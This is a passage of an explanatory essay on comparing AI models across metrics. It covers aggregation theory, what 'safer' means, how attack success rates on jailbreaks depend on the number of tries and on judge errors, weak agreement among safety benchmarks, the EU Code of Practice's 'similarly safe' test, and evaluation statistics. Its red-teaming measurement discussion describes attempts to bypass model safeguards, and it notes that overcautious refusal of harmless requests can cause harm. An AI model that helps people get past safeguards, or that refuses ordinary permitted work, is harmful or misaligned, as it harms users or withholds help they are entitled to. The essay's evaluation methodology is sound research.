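Another version of this approach rejects unrestricted domain. The philosopher Michael Morreau points out that a scientific theory could not have been simpler than it is, so a rule for comparing theories need not cover cases where it is simpler. A model's test results could easily have been different, so the point is weaker for AI. Without unrestricted domain, the theorem still applies if the models are varied enough and only their values matter, because even known values can be written as numbers in infinitely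 many equivalent ways.

#### Comparisons between dimensions

The usual response to Arrow's theorem is to allow comparisons between one person's gain and another's. The equivalent here would be to compare gains on different dimensions, for instance by claiming that the step from "fair" to "good" is as big as a gain of 2 hours in time horizon. Hedden and Nebel find this unappealing because they think it makes no sense to compare how free a country's elections are with how well it protects civil liberties. Such comparisons are even harder to make sense of when the dimensions are measured on different types of scale.

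"Makes no sense" seems too strong, because van Rooij and Doetjes discuss ordinary sentences like "A is better at mathematics than B is at coding". But such sentences only order the two skills and don't set a rate between them. A rate requires differences of a definite size on both scales, which ordinal grades don't provide.

### Degrees instead of numbers

Hedden and Nebel's own solution starts from an ambiguity in the numbers. Suppose two people measure the same boxes, and every number on one list is double the number on the other. The person with the larger numbers may think the boxes are twice as long, wide and tall, or may have measured in half-inches while the other used inches. We can't tell which from the lists alone.

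Morreau and Weymark show how this ambiguity can exclude a reasonable rule. A government must choose between two policies that affect two people. It prefers the policy with the larger total well-being unless someone falls below a threshold of 30 in the original unit, in which case it helps the worse-off person.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original well-being | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | Policy 1, which has the larger total |
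| Well-being falls by half | 20 and 35 | 25 and 25 | Policy 2, which is better for the worse-off person |
| The same lower well-being, in a unit half the size | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | Policy 2, since only the unit has changed |

The first and last rows contain the same numbers, so independence requires the government to make the same choice in both. But people are actually worse off in the last row, which gives the government a good reason to choose differently. A rule that uses only the numbers cannot take this into account.

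The remedy in *Utils and Shmutils* (Nebel 2021) is to rank quantities with their units attached instead of bare numbers. *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel 2023) extends the idea to ordinal scales, and Hedden and Nebel extend it to mixtures of scale types. The aggregation function then takes degrees as inputs instead of numbers. Degrees are the things the numbers stand for, such as a length of time or the grade "good", so a horizon of 3 hours and one of 180 minutes are the same degree.

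The type of scale now depends on how the degrees themselves relate to each other, so we can define it without listing permissible transformations of numbers.

The puzzle about L and M came from treating 5 as a better grade than 4. Both numbers stood for "excellent", so L did not improve when its number rose.

The theorem remains valid for degrees, but its invariance condition becomes much less plausible. Changing the unit doesn't change a degree, so the condition now requires the ranking to stay the same under certain real changes, such as a doubling of every model's time horizon. A firm whose longest jobs take 6 hours might accept a worse grade to raise the time horizon from 3 hours to 5, but not from 6 to 10. The condition would forbid that preference for no obvious reason.

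The condition has even less force for a short list of grades. The theorem assumes a continuous range of degrees, like the real numbers, and Hedden and Nebel doubt that every ordinal dimension has one. The only way to map four grades onto themselves while keeping their order is to leave each where it is. An evaluator could then treat "excellent" as multiplying a model's time horizon by 5/3 compared with "good". L and M would tie, and they would still tie if both horizons doubled.

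Nebel considers that someone might defend the invariance condition by arguing that perhaps nobody could tell if everyone's well-being doubled, so a ranking that depended on such a change would be unknowable. Nebel replies that we could still know how to rank many pairs of options, and that a ranking may be true even if it is unknowable. The worry hardly applies to time horizons, because a clock can measure the difference between 3 hours and 6. It is more serious for capability on the Epoch index, because benchmark scores cannot determine the index's zero point. A rule for the index should therefore refer to gaps between named models and not to a level such as 150 in itself.

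### Choosing a rate of exchange

Without the invariance condition, many aggregation functions satisfy all the other conditions. Hedden and Nebel give one as an illustration, without recommending it. It assigns a number to each ordinal degree and uses a reference difference on the interval scale and a reference degree on the ratio scale. It then measures everything against these references and adds the results.

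For AI models, the reference difference could be the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the Epoch index, and the reference degree could be a time horizon of 1 hour. Each reference counts as 1 regardless of the units or scale used to report it. But changing the reference horizon from 1 hour to 10 hours would give each hour a tenth of the weight and could reverse the ranking.

The value a customer places on each measure can change which model it prefers. Of two invented models, A is 4 percentage points ahead on the coding test, while B has a horizon 2 hours longer and a grade of "good" rather than "fair". Two customers both value an hour of horizon at 1 percentage point on the coding test. A software team that uses the model only for its own code rarely meets a harmful request, so it values the step from "fair" to "good" at 1 point. A school that will let pupils use the model for programming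 lessons values the same step at 3 points. B's advantages are therefore worth 3 points to the team, which prefers A, and 5 points to the school, which prefers B.

| | Software team | School |
|---|---|---|
| A's lead on the coding test | 4 points | 4 points |
| Value of B's longer horizon | 2 points | 2 points |
| Value of B's better grade | 1 point | 3 points |
| Result | A is ahead by 1 point | B is ahead by 1 point |

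Both rates are defensible, and neither customer has misread a score or mixed up units. Renumbering the grades would not change either result, because each customer valued the step from "fair" to "good", not the numbers 2 and 3. Hedden and Nebel's solution allows both overall comparisons but gives no reason to prefer one to the other. They regard the wide choice of functions as an advantage because different concepts may need different principles, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to announce that A is better.

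Nebel admits that some rules of this kind are ugly, and calls one "particularly grotesque" because it picks an arbitrary number for every level of an ordinal scale and adds the numbers up as if they were part of moral reality. The customers' rates are easier to defend, because four grades have only three steps between them and the school can explain its 3 points by how much a harmful answer to a pupil would damage the school. That explanation comes from the school's situation, not from the reviewers' grades. The rate means only that a step between grades and 3 percentage points count equally towards what the school wants, not that they are the same size in any general sense.

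Sometimes two models can be compared without deciding how much the grade is worth. If everyone agreed that an hour of horizon is worth at least 2 points, B's longer horizon would make up for A's lead on the coding test. B's better grade would then put it ahead, however little the grade was worth.

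## When one model can be called safer than another

The comparison of A and B has so far left out their attack success rates (lower is safer), which are 12% for A and 5% for B. The two rates measure different things, because testers had ten tries at each request with A and only one with B. Even if the tests had matched, they would have covered only one of the properties people mean when they call a model safer.

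### Four meanings of "safer"

A developer may call a model safer because it behaves better on tests, for instance by refusing more harmful requests. A security researcher may mean that it resists misuse better, so people who try to bypass its safeguards succeed less often. A biologist may mean that it has fewer dangerous capabilities because it knows less that would help someone make a weapon. An insurer may mean that it causes less expected harm in use, calculated by multiplying the probability of each kind of harm by its severity and adding the results.

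The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary set of rules from July 2025, similarly distinguishes risks that come from a model's capabilities, from its propensities (what it tends to do) and from its affordances, such as the tools it can use and the number of people who use it. Developers who sign the Code agree to estimate the probability and severity of the harm that could result.

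An invented pair of models, T and U, shows how the four meanings can come apart.

| Meaning of "safer" | Model T | Model U | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on tests | Complies with 1% of harmful requests | Complies with 3% | T |
| Resistance to misuse | Attack success rate of 30% with ten tries | 10% with ten tries | U |
| Dangerous capability | Answers 80% of questions about hazardous biology | Answers 50% | U |
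| Expected harm in use | 120 units a year | 1,000 units a year | T |

The last row depends on who uses the models. T's developer sells it only to laboratories it has checked, and 100 people a year try to misuse it, each with one request and ten attempts. U is open to the public, and 10,000 people try to misuse it. At the attack success rates in the table, 30 people succeed with T and 1,000 with U. Suppose a success with U does 1 unit of harm and a success with T does 4, because T is more capable. T then causes 120 units of harm and U causes 1,000. If 1,000 people tried to misuse each model, T would cause 1,200 units and U would cause 100, so U would be safer in this sense too.

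A single score can also mix two of these meanings. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, so a low score suggests little dangerous capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 1,000 of its questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to answer 666. They counted refusals as wrong answers, so the model could score at most 33.4%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The low score reflects the model's caution and is weak evidence about its knowledge. To measure dangerous capability, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Under the Code, developers are to provide evaluators with such a version where appropriate, if it exists.

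### Safe enough and safer

Developers often say that a model is safe enough to release, which compares the model with a threshold, not with another model. Under the Code, a developer divides each serious risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It agrees to release the model only if the risk is acceptable.

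Each developer sets its own safety thresholds, so a model that passes may be less safe than one that fails. Suppose that on the same test, one developer accepts an attack success rate of up to 5% and another accepts up to 20%. A model at 6% would fail under the first developer's threshold, and a model at 19% would pass under the second's, even though the first model is much harder to misuse. A model can also be much safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough.

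The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in the tests. Two models with the same risk could therefore get different verdicts because one developer tested its model more thoroughly and needed a smaller margin. That is sensible for a decision about release, but it means the verdicts depend on the strength of the evidence as well as the risk of the models.

### What an attack success rate measures

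Companies and researchers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often don't support such conclusions. They draw a parallel with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the old one. These figures matter to doctors as estimates of future patients' chances of survival. Comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would not be meaningful, however large the trial.

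An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite value only when someone has specified what counts as a success, which harmful requests matter, what attackers can do, and how the results of several tries combine into one result per request. Chouldechova and colleagues say that two rates can be meaningfully compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities (which they call conceptual coherence) and the observed rates validly measure those probabilities.

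A valid safety comparison between two models requires tests that measure the same thing for both. Running the same test on both doesn't guarantee this, because one developer may have trained its model on the test's questions. The tests also don't always have to be identical. For example, comparing the risk of toxic speech in English and in French requires the same definition of toxic speech but different test questions.

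Their clearest example of a failure is a 2023 article that compared two methods of attack on a version of Llama 2, an older model from Meta. The article reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. For the rival, the researchers generated one response to each request. For their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request and judged the one that another model had picked as most promising. If each response has a probability p of being a success, and the responses are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

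1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%. Most of the 58-point gap could therefore come from the number of tries, though the new method may still be better than its rival.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 100 requests and 49 settings of the model. The one-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries changed much more, and rose under settings that made the responses more varied. Under those settings, some requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly offset each other in the one-try average, but a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

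Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they checked a large study of 17 attack methods. The study had given each method about 50 tries but its baseline, the unmodified requests, only one. On one Llama 2 model, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best method 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries, 83% succeeded. They used a different judge to decide what counted as a success, so the two results are not exactly comparable, but the extra tries seem to account for most of the best method's advantage.

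### One try against ten

The same formula shows that the rates of the two invented models, A and B, are weak evidence of which is harder to misuse. B's rate is 5% with one try per request, but its rate with ten tries depends on whether the successes come from a few requests or are spread over many.

| How attacks on B succeed | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always on 5% of requests, never on the rest | 5% | 5% |
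| Half the time on 10% of requests, never on the rest | 5% | 10% |
| A quarter of the time on 20% of requests, never on the rest | 5% | 19% |
| 5% of the time on every request | 5% | 40% |

The first and last rows show the limits of B's success rate with ten tries. The rate can't fall below 5%, because extra tries never undo a success. It is highest when every request has the same chance of success, because further tries on a request are wasted once one has succeeded. A's rate of 12% with ten tries is well inside this range, so the data don't determine which model is more resistant. If attacks on B succeed about 42% of the time on 12% of the requests and never on the others, the two models tie.

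Working backwards from A's result doesn't show which model has the lower rate with one try. A's rate with one try could be as low as 1.3%, if every request has the same chance of succeeding, or as high as 12%, if the same requests succeed every time. B's rate of 5% falls within that range.

The upper limit of 40% also assumes that the tries on each request are independent and equally likely to succeed. If testers used ten different prompts that each succeeded on a different 5% of the requests, B's ten-try rate would be 50%. Attackers who learned from each failure could succeed even more often. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If B's 5% came from 100 requests, its true one-try rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

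Even complete data might not show that one model is more resistant in general. Suppose attacks on one model always succeed on 5% of requests and never on the rest, while attacks on another have a 2% chance on every request. The second model is safer against one try, at 2% against 5%, but the first is safer against ten, at 5% against 18%. The order changes at the third try, so the right comparison depends on how persistent attackers are likely to be. A company that blocks accounts after one suspicious request might care most about the one-try rate, while a developer whose model anyone can download cannot limit the number of tries.

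Chouldechova and colleagues describe comparable probabilities as a necessary condition for a meaningful comparison, which seems slightly too strong. If A's rate with ten tries had been 4% instead of 12%, and the tests had otherwise matched, A would have been more resistant than B at ten tries, because B's rate with that many tries could not be below 5%. Models tested with different numbers of tries can therefore still be ranked if the one given more tries has the lower rate, but in the invented example it has the higher rate.

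### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

Attack success rates measured with the same number of tries can still mislead if the requests aren't harmful. The study of 17 attack methods used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. On requests like these, the model with the higher attack success rate may just be more helpful.

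The judge, which is usually another language model, also makes mistakes. If it makes different mistakes with different models, it can create a gap where none exists:

reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

In an example from the same paper, attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of the real successes and counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% of the successes and miscounts 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. Equal judge accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that the model with the lower reported rate is safer.

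Miscounted failures matter most when the true rate is low. If the judge wrongly counted 5% of harmless responses as successes, a model that never gave a forbidden response would have a reported rate of 5%, the same as B's. If one success in ten tries were enough to count, its reported rate would be about 40%, assuming the judge's errors were independent.

Changing the judge has reversed which of two models looked safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a judge that followed fixed rules put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the responses, the rates were 64% and 36%. In the same study, the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

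### Different metrics with the same name

Comparing only scores with the same name does not reliably avoid these problems. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and recorded how their metrics work. Metrics that shared a familiar name often used different judges, units and ways of combining results.

| Name or family | Some of the things it can measure |
|---|---|
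| Accuracy | Labelling content correctly, answering short factual questions, or following explicit rules |
| Safety score | Never leaking forbidden information, an equally weighted score for personalised safety, or a weighted score for medical safety |
| Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or declining to answer when uncertain |
| Attack success rate | All successes, successes by distinct strategies, or successes graded by severity |

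Refusal rates are probably the easiest to misread, because a high rate is good if the requests are harmful and bad if they are harmless. Attack success rates can be ambiguous too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even "Top-1", a more precise term, has two meanings. One article counts a success on a request if any of several versions of the attack works. Another reports the success rate of the single version that works on the most requests. On the same results, the first rate is never lower than the second and can be much higher.

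Benchmarks can also report nearly the same measurement under several names. NESSiE, a test of whether models keep information from people who shouldn't have it, reports a safety score, a helpfulness score and a joint score, all from the same pairs of tasks, so three good scores are not three independent pieces of evidence. The joint score is still useful because a model gets credit only if it withholds the information in one task and provides it in the other. A model that always refuses would get full marks for safety and a joint score of zero. A model that scores 90% on both safety and helpfulness could have a joint score anywhere from 80% to 90%.

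Solanke gives examples of reused names, which are enough to show that a shared name isn't evidence of a shared metric. But Solanke doesn't count how often names are reused across the catalogue, so the examples don't show how often readers will wrongly assume that two metrics are the same.

### Weak agreement among safety benchmarks

Benchmarks that measure the same kind of safety should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai and colleagues tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They excluded four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer format distorted the results, then calculated rank correlations for the remaining 48.

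Benchmarks for the same concept agreed much less on safety than on capability, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. Among benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for recognising unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. In those cases, one benchmark's ranking of two models is almost no help in predicting how another will rank them. The gap between safety and capability was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so older models are not the cause.

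Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted whether a model would get a question right, first using a single ability shared by two benchmarks and then using a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by 0.012 for capability benchmarks with the same concept and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both improvements are small, but the one for safety is almost three times as large.

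Some of the agreement that did exist came from how the tests were designed. Gender bias and racial bias scores from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for either bias from two different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge also tended to agree with each other, whatever they were meant to measure. Two safety benchmarks can therefore appear to confirm each other because they share a method.

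The strongest conflict was between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Models that were better at one tended to be worse at the other. The average correlation between benchmarks for the two behaviours was −0.42, or −0.48 when a different language model judged the responses on four of the benchmarks. A good refusal score therefore partly reflects a general tendency to refuse. In some cases overcaution only makes a model less useful, but in others it makes the model less safe, since refusing to explain how to treat a burn, for example, could do real harm.

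Desai and colleagues warn that weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are bad. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs, including heart rate and breathing, which need not correlate. Safety may likewise consist of several separate parts that share a label. Whether or not the benchmarks are bad, a developer whose model does better on one bias benchmark can say so, but needs more evidence to claim that the model is less biased, and much more to claim that it is safer.

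### Safety scores that follow capability

A more capable model may get a better safety score without any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed a general capability score. The title refers to presenting progress in capability as progress in safety.

The newer study found a clear case in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15. This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that developers reported when they released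 GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The effect was much smaller across benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Their correlations with capability, ignoring sign, were on average only 0.04 stronger than their correlations with other kinds of safety. Scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to get worse as capability rose. A more capable model can therefore look safer on one set of benchmarks and less safe on another, even if its developer did nothing about safety.

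A safety score can correlate with capability without being misleading. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But such a score is weak evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded, and it doesn't measure whether the model is harder to misuse. Comparing models of similar capability would be a better test of the safety work.

### The European test for a "similarly safe or safer" model

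The Code of Practice is one of the few documents that attach legal consequences to a comparison of safety. It is voluntary, but the European Commission has confirmed it as an adequate way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's page on the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the test.

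The test compares a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or must have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. Its details must be well known to the developer making the comparison, and there must be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three conditions:

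1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There are no known differences in the models' design, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other good reason to expect one.

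The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

The second condition is close to a dominance rule in which lower scores are better, because the benchmarks measure dangerous capability. A new model fails if it scores clearly higher on even one benchmark, however low its other scores are. The condition is looser than dominance because it allows minor increases and doesn't require the new model to score lower on any benchmark. Passing therefore shows at most that the new model is about as safe as the reference model. The third condition makes the whole test stricter, because a model with lower scores on every benchmark can still fail if it has weaker safeguards or access to more tools.

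A model can also fail the test and still be safer in use. Suppose a new model scores 60% on an evaluation of cyberattack skills and the reference model scores 50%, but attackers get past the new model's safeguards 2% of the time and the reference model's 30% of the time. The new model would probably cause less harm with the same users, yet it fails the second condition unless the extra 10 points count as a minor increase. This caution is reasonable because the capability remains if the safeguards fail. It also means that a developer's most capable new model will rarely pass, while a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model often might.

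If developers compared each model only with the one before, the minor increases in risk that the Code allows could add up to a large one. The Code seems to prevent this, because a newer model can serve as a reference only after a full assessment, and a model that relied on the exemptions has skipped parts of one. But models from before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment, so a new model may count as "similarly safe" to one whose safety nobody has shown to the same standard.

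Passing the test reduces a developer's duties under the Code.

| Duty under the Code | Effect of "similarly safe or safer" status |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model | Not required for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required for that risk |
| Update the report on a leading model every six months | Not required if the model has the status for every risk the developer has identified |
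| Publish a summary of the report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer must still justify the status in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The status is therefore the developer's own conclusion, which the AI Office can examine, not an official finding that the model is safe. Following the Code also does not conclusively prove that a developer has complied with the AI Act.

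The first two exemptions make mistakes harder to catch, because a developer that wrongly concludes its new model is similarly safe no longer needs the outside testing most likely to reveal the error. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe and loses its own status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped, which partly remedies the problem.

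The Code relies on another comparison but does not give a test for it. Developers don't have to follow its security rules, which protect models from theft, for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The European Commission specifies that the comparison uses a single version of each model, but not how to combine each model's capabilities. A model might be worse than a downloadable one at mathematics, coding and biology but better at finding security flaws. It could well be inferior on an overall index, but its developer would still have to protect it under a dominance rule, which counts a model as inferior only if it is better at nothing.

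## How to report a comparison across metrics

A developer that called its model "inferior" to a downloadable one would have to choose its own method of comparison, and nobody could check the conclusion without knowing the method. The same goes for any claim that one model is more capable or safer than another. A report that follows these steps, in this order, gives readers what they need:

1. Name the construct and its dimensions.
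2. For each dimension, state the metric, its type of scale and whether higher or lower is better.
3. Say whether the testing conditions matched, and describe any that differed.
4. Give the difference between the models on each metric, with its uncertainty.
5. Say whether one model dominates the other.
6. If neither does, give the weights under which each one leads.
7. Choose wording no stronger than the scales and the evidence permit.

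Evaluators should decide what they want to measure and which metrics to use before they see any scores. Two equally good models tested on 20 benchmarks will each lead on about ten, so a developer that picks benchmarks after seeing the scores can nearly always find some on which its model leads.

A metric's name is rarely enough to identify it. Solanke recommends that every benchmark come with a standard record of what its metric means, who or what judges the answers, how the results are combined and where the definition differs from the usual one. For an attack success rate, that record would include the number of tries.

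### Testing conditions

An AI agent is a model plus a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), the software that gives the model its tools, feeds errors back to it and decides when it should retry or stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that xAI's model Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with xAI's own scaffold than with another scaffold, SWE-agent. Adding one search tool raised scores by about 2 points, enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tool helped different models about equally, so the order presumably changes only if one model has it and the other doesn't.

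Prompts can have a similar effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested four prompting strategies with three older models on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku under one strategy, tied with Claude Sonnet under another, came between them under a third and finished last under the fourth. With only 15 tasks, chance may explain part of the variation.

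Even when every model gets the same scaffold, the comparison can favor the models that the scaffold suits best. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 combinations of model and scaffold. The best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models varied across the three benchmarks, while Kimi did best with the same scaffold on all of them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) therefore advises testing each model with several scaffolds when the goal is to compare the models themselves. If the claim is about a model and scaffold that customers will use together, one scaffold is enough, but evaluators should name it in the claim.

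The computing budget affects scores a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Scores rose by an average of 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, they rose by 0.3 points.

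The same researchers let models submit more than one answer and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 17 points to the score for first answers. The gain was 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they weren't. Most users can't tell a model whether its answer is correct, so a score obtained with that feedback is a poor guide to the results they would get.

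Newer models tend to gain more from a large token budget, so a low limit can hide part of their lead. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where McFadyen works, measured 80% time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that the horizon at the frontier was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI recommends publishing a curve of scores against budget. McFadyen and colleagues want models compared at matched budgets, but a report also has to state what was matched. Two models with equal token limits can cost very different amounts to run, and a buyer may care more about what each can do for $10.

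Even the computer that runs the test can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model, using one scaffold, under six settings for memory and processing power. The model scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits than with the strictest ones. On one task, some models begin by installing large software libraries and run out of memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch. Strict limits therefore reward economical programming, which slightly changes what the test measures. Anthropic suggests doubting leads of less than 3 points on such tests until the settings are known to match. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0.

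Scores also vary between runs of the same setup. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports that, in a set of 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run used.

| What changed | Test | Change in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 | 14 to 16 points | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
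| Prompting strategy | 15 customer-service tasks, GPT-4o | 27 points (4 tasks) | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |
| Number of answers allowed | Humanity's Last Exam | 17 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Token budget | Humanity's Last Exam | 12 points on average | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Memory and processing power | Terminal-Bench 2.0, one Claude model | 6 points | Anthropic |
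| Nothing except the run | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |

Most of these are large effects that researchers went looking for, so a typical mismatch probably has a smaller effect. But the leading models are often only a few points apart, and any effect in the table could produce a gap that large.

### The uncertainty of a difference

Few benchmark papers report how uncertain their scores are. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 papers reported any statistics. Those that do often give each model's score a separate margin of error. Readers then check whether the margins overlap, which is a poor way to judge a difference, especially when both models answered the same questions.

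*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the chance that a model answers the same question differently each time from the chance that the test might have contained different questions. If two models took different tests, one may have had easier questions, but if they took the same test, an unusually easy set raises both scores, and most of its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison makes use of this by calculating the difference on each question before averaging.

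*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the formulas for the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary by chance:

unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

paired standard error = SD_d / √N

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores, N is the number of questions, and SD_d is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences. The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 times its standard error.

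Overlap between two models' confidence intervals doesn't show that the difference in their scores is due to chance. Suppose that the coding test for the invented models A and B had 200 problems, and that A solved 196 (98%) and B solved 188 (94%). The 95% interval for A's score runs from 96.1% to 99.9%, and the interval for B's runs from 90.7% to 97.3%. These intervals overlap, but the unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero.

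The paired interval depends on which problems each model failed. A failed 4 and B failed 12.

| A's 4 failures | Solved only by A | Solved only by B | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B failed all 4 too | 8 | 0 | 1.3 to 6.7 points |
| B failed 2 of them | 10 | 2 | 0.7 to 7.3 points |
| B solved all 4 | 12 | 4 | 0.1 to 7.9 points |

Pairing helps most when the models fail on the same problems, and in the last row it doesn't help at all. These intervals are rough because the models differ on so few problems. An exact check calculates the chance that fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as the problems that only one model solved. That chance is under 1% for 8 to 0, about 4% for 10 to 2 and about 8% for 12 to 4. For the 12 to 4 split, the evidence that A is ahead is weaker than the interval suggests.

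Averaging several attempts at each question reduces the effect of random variation in a model's answers. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. For two models that score around 50%, a lead has to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Readers usually can't calculate a paired interval, because developers seldom publish results for each question. But they can often approximate the paired standard error. Wang found that on many tests, with one attempt per question, it is close to the standard error of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions.

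By this rule, Claude Opus 5.5's 4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode is too small to establish that Opus is better at these tasks, though it may well be. With 132 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error for the difference would be about 8.5 points either way. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists three attempts per task on this test, which could reduce the margin to about 5 points at best.

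When a report compares many models, some gaps will also look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models, and at least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The paper also compared six real models, all small and fairly old, on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs seemed to differ significantly, but only three still did after a correction for the number of pairs. Pairing results by question did not change the number of significant differences here, so its benefit varies. A claim that a model is the best of ten involves nine comparisons and needs the same kind of correction.

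Intervals also leave out uncertainty from anything the evaluator held fixed. A paired interval for two models tested in one scaffold accounts for the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, but not for how the difference between the models might change in another scaffold.

### Dominance, weights and wording

An uncertain lead also makes it harder to say whether one model dominates another. If a model is clearly ahead on nine tests and half a point behind on the tenth, where the margin of error is 3 points, the report should say that it leads on nine and that the tenth shows no clear difference. Reporting that neither model dominates would be true of the raw scores but misleading.

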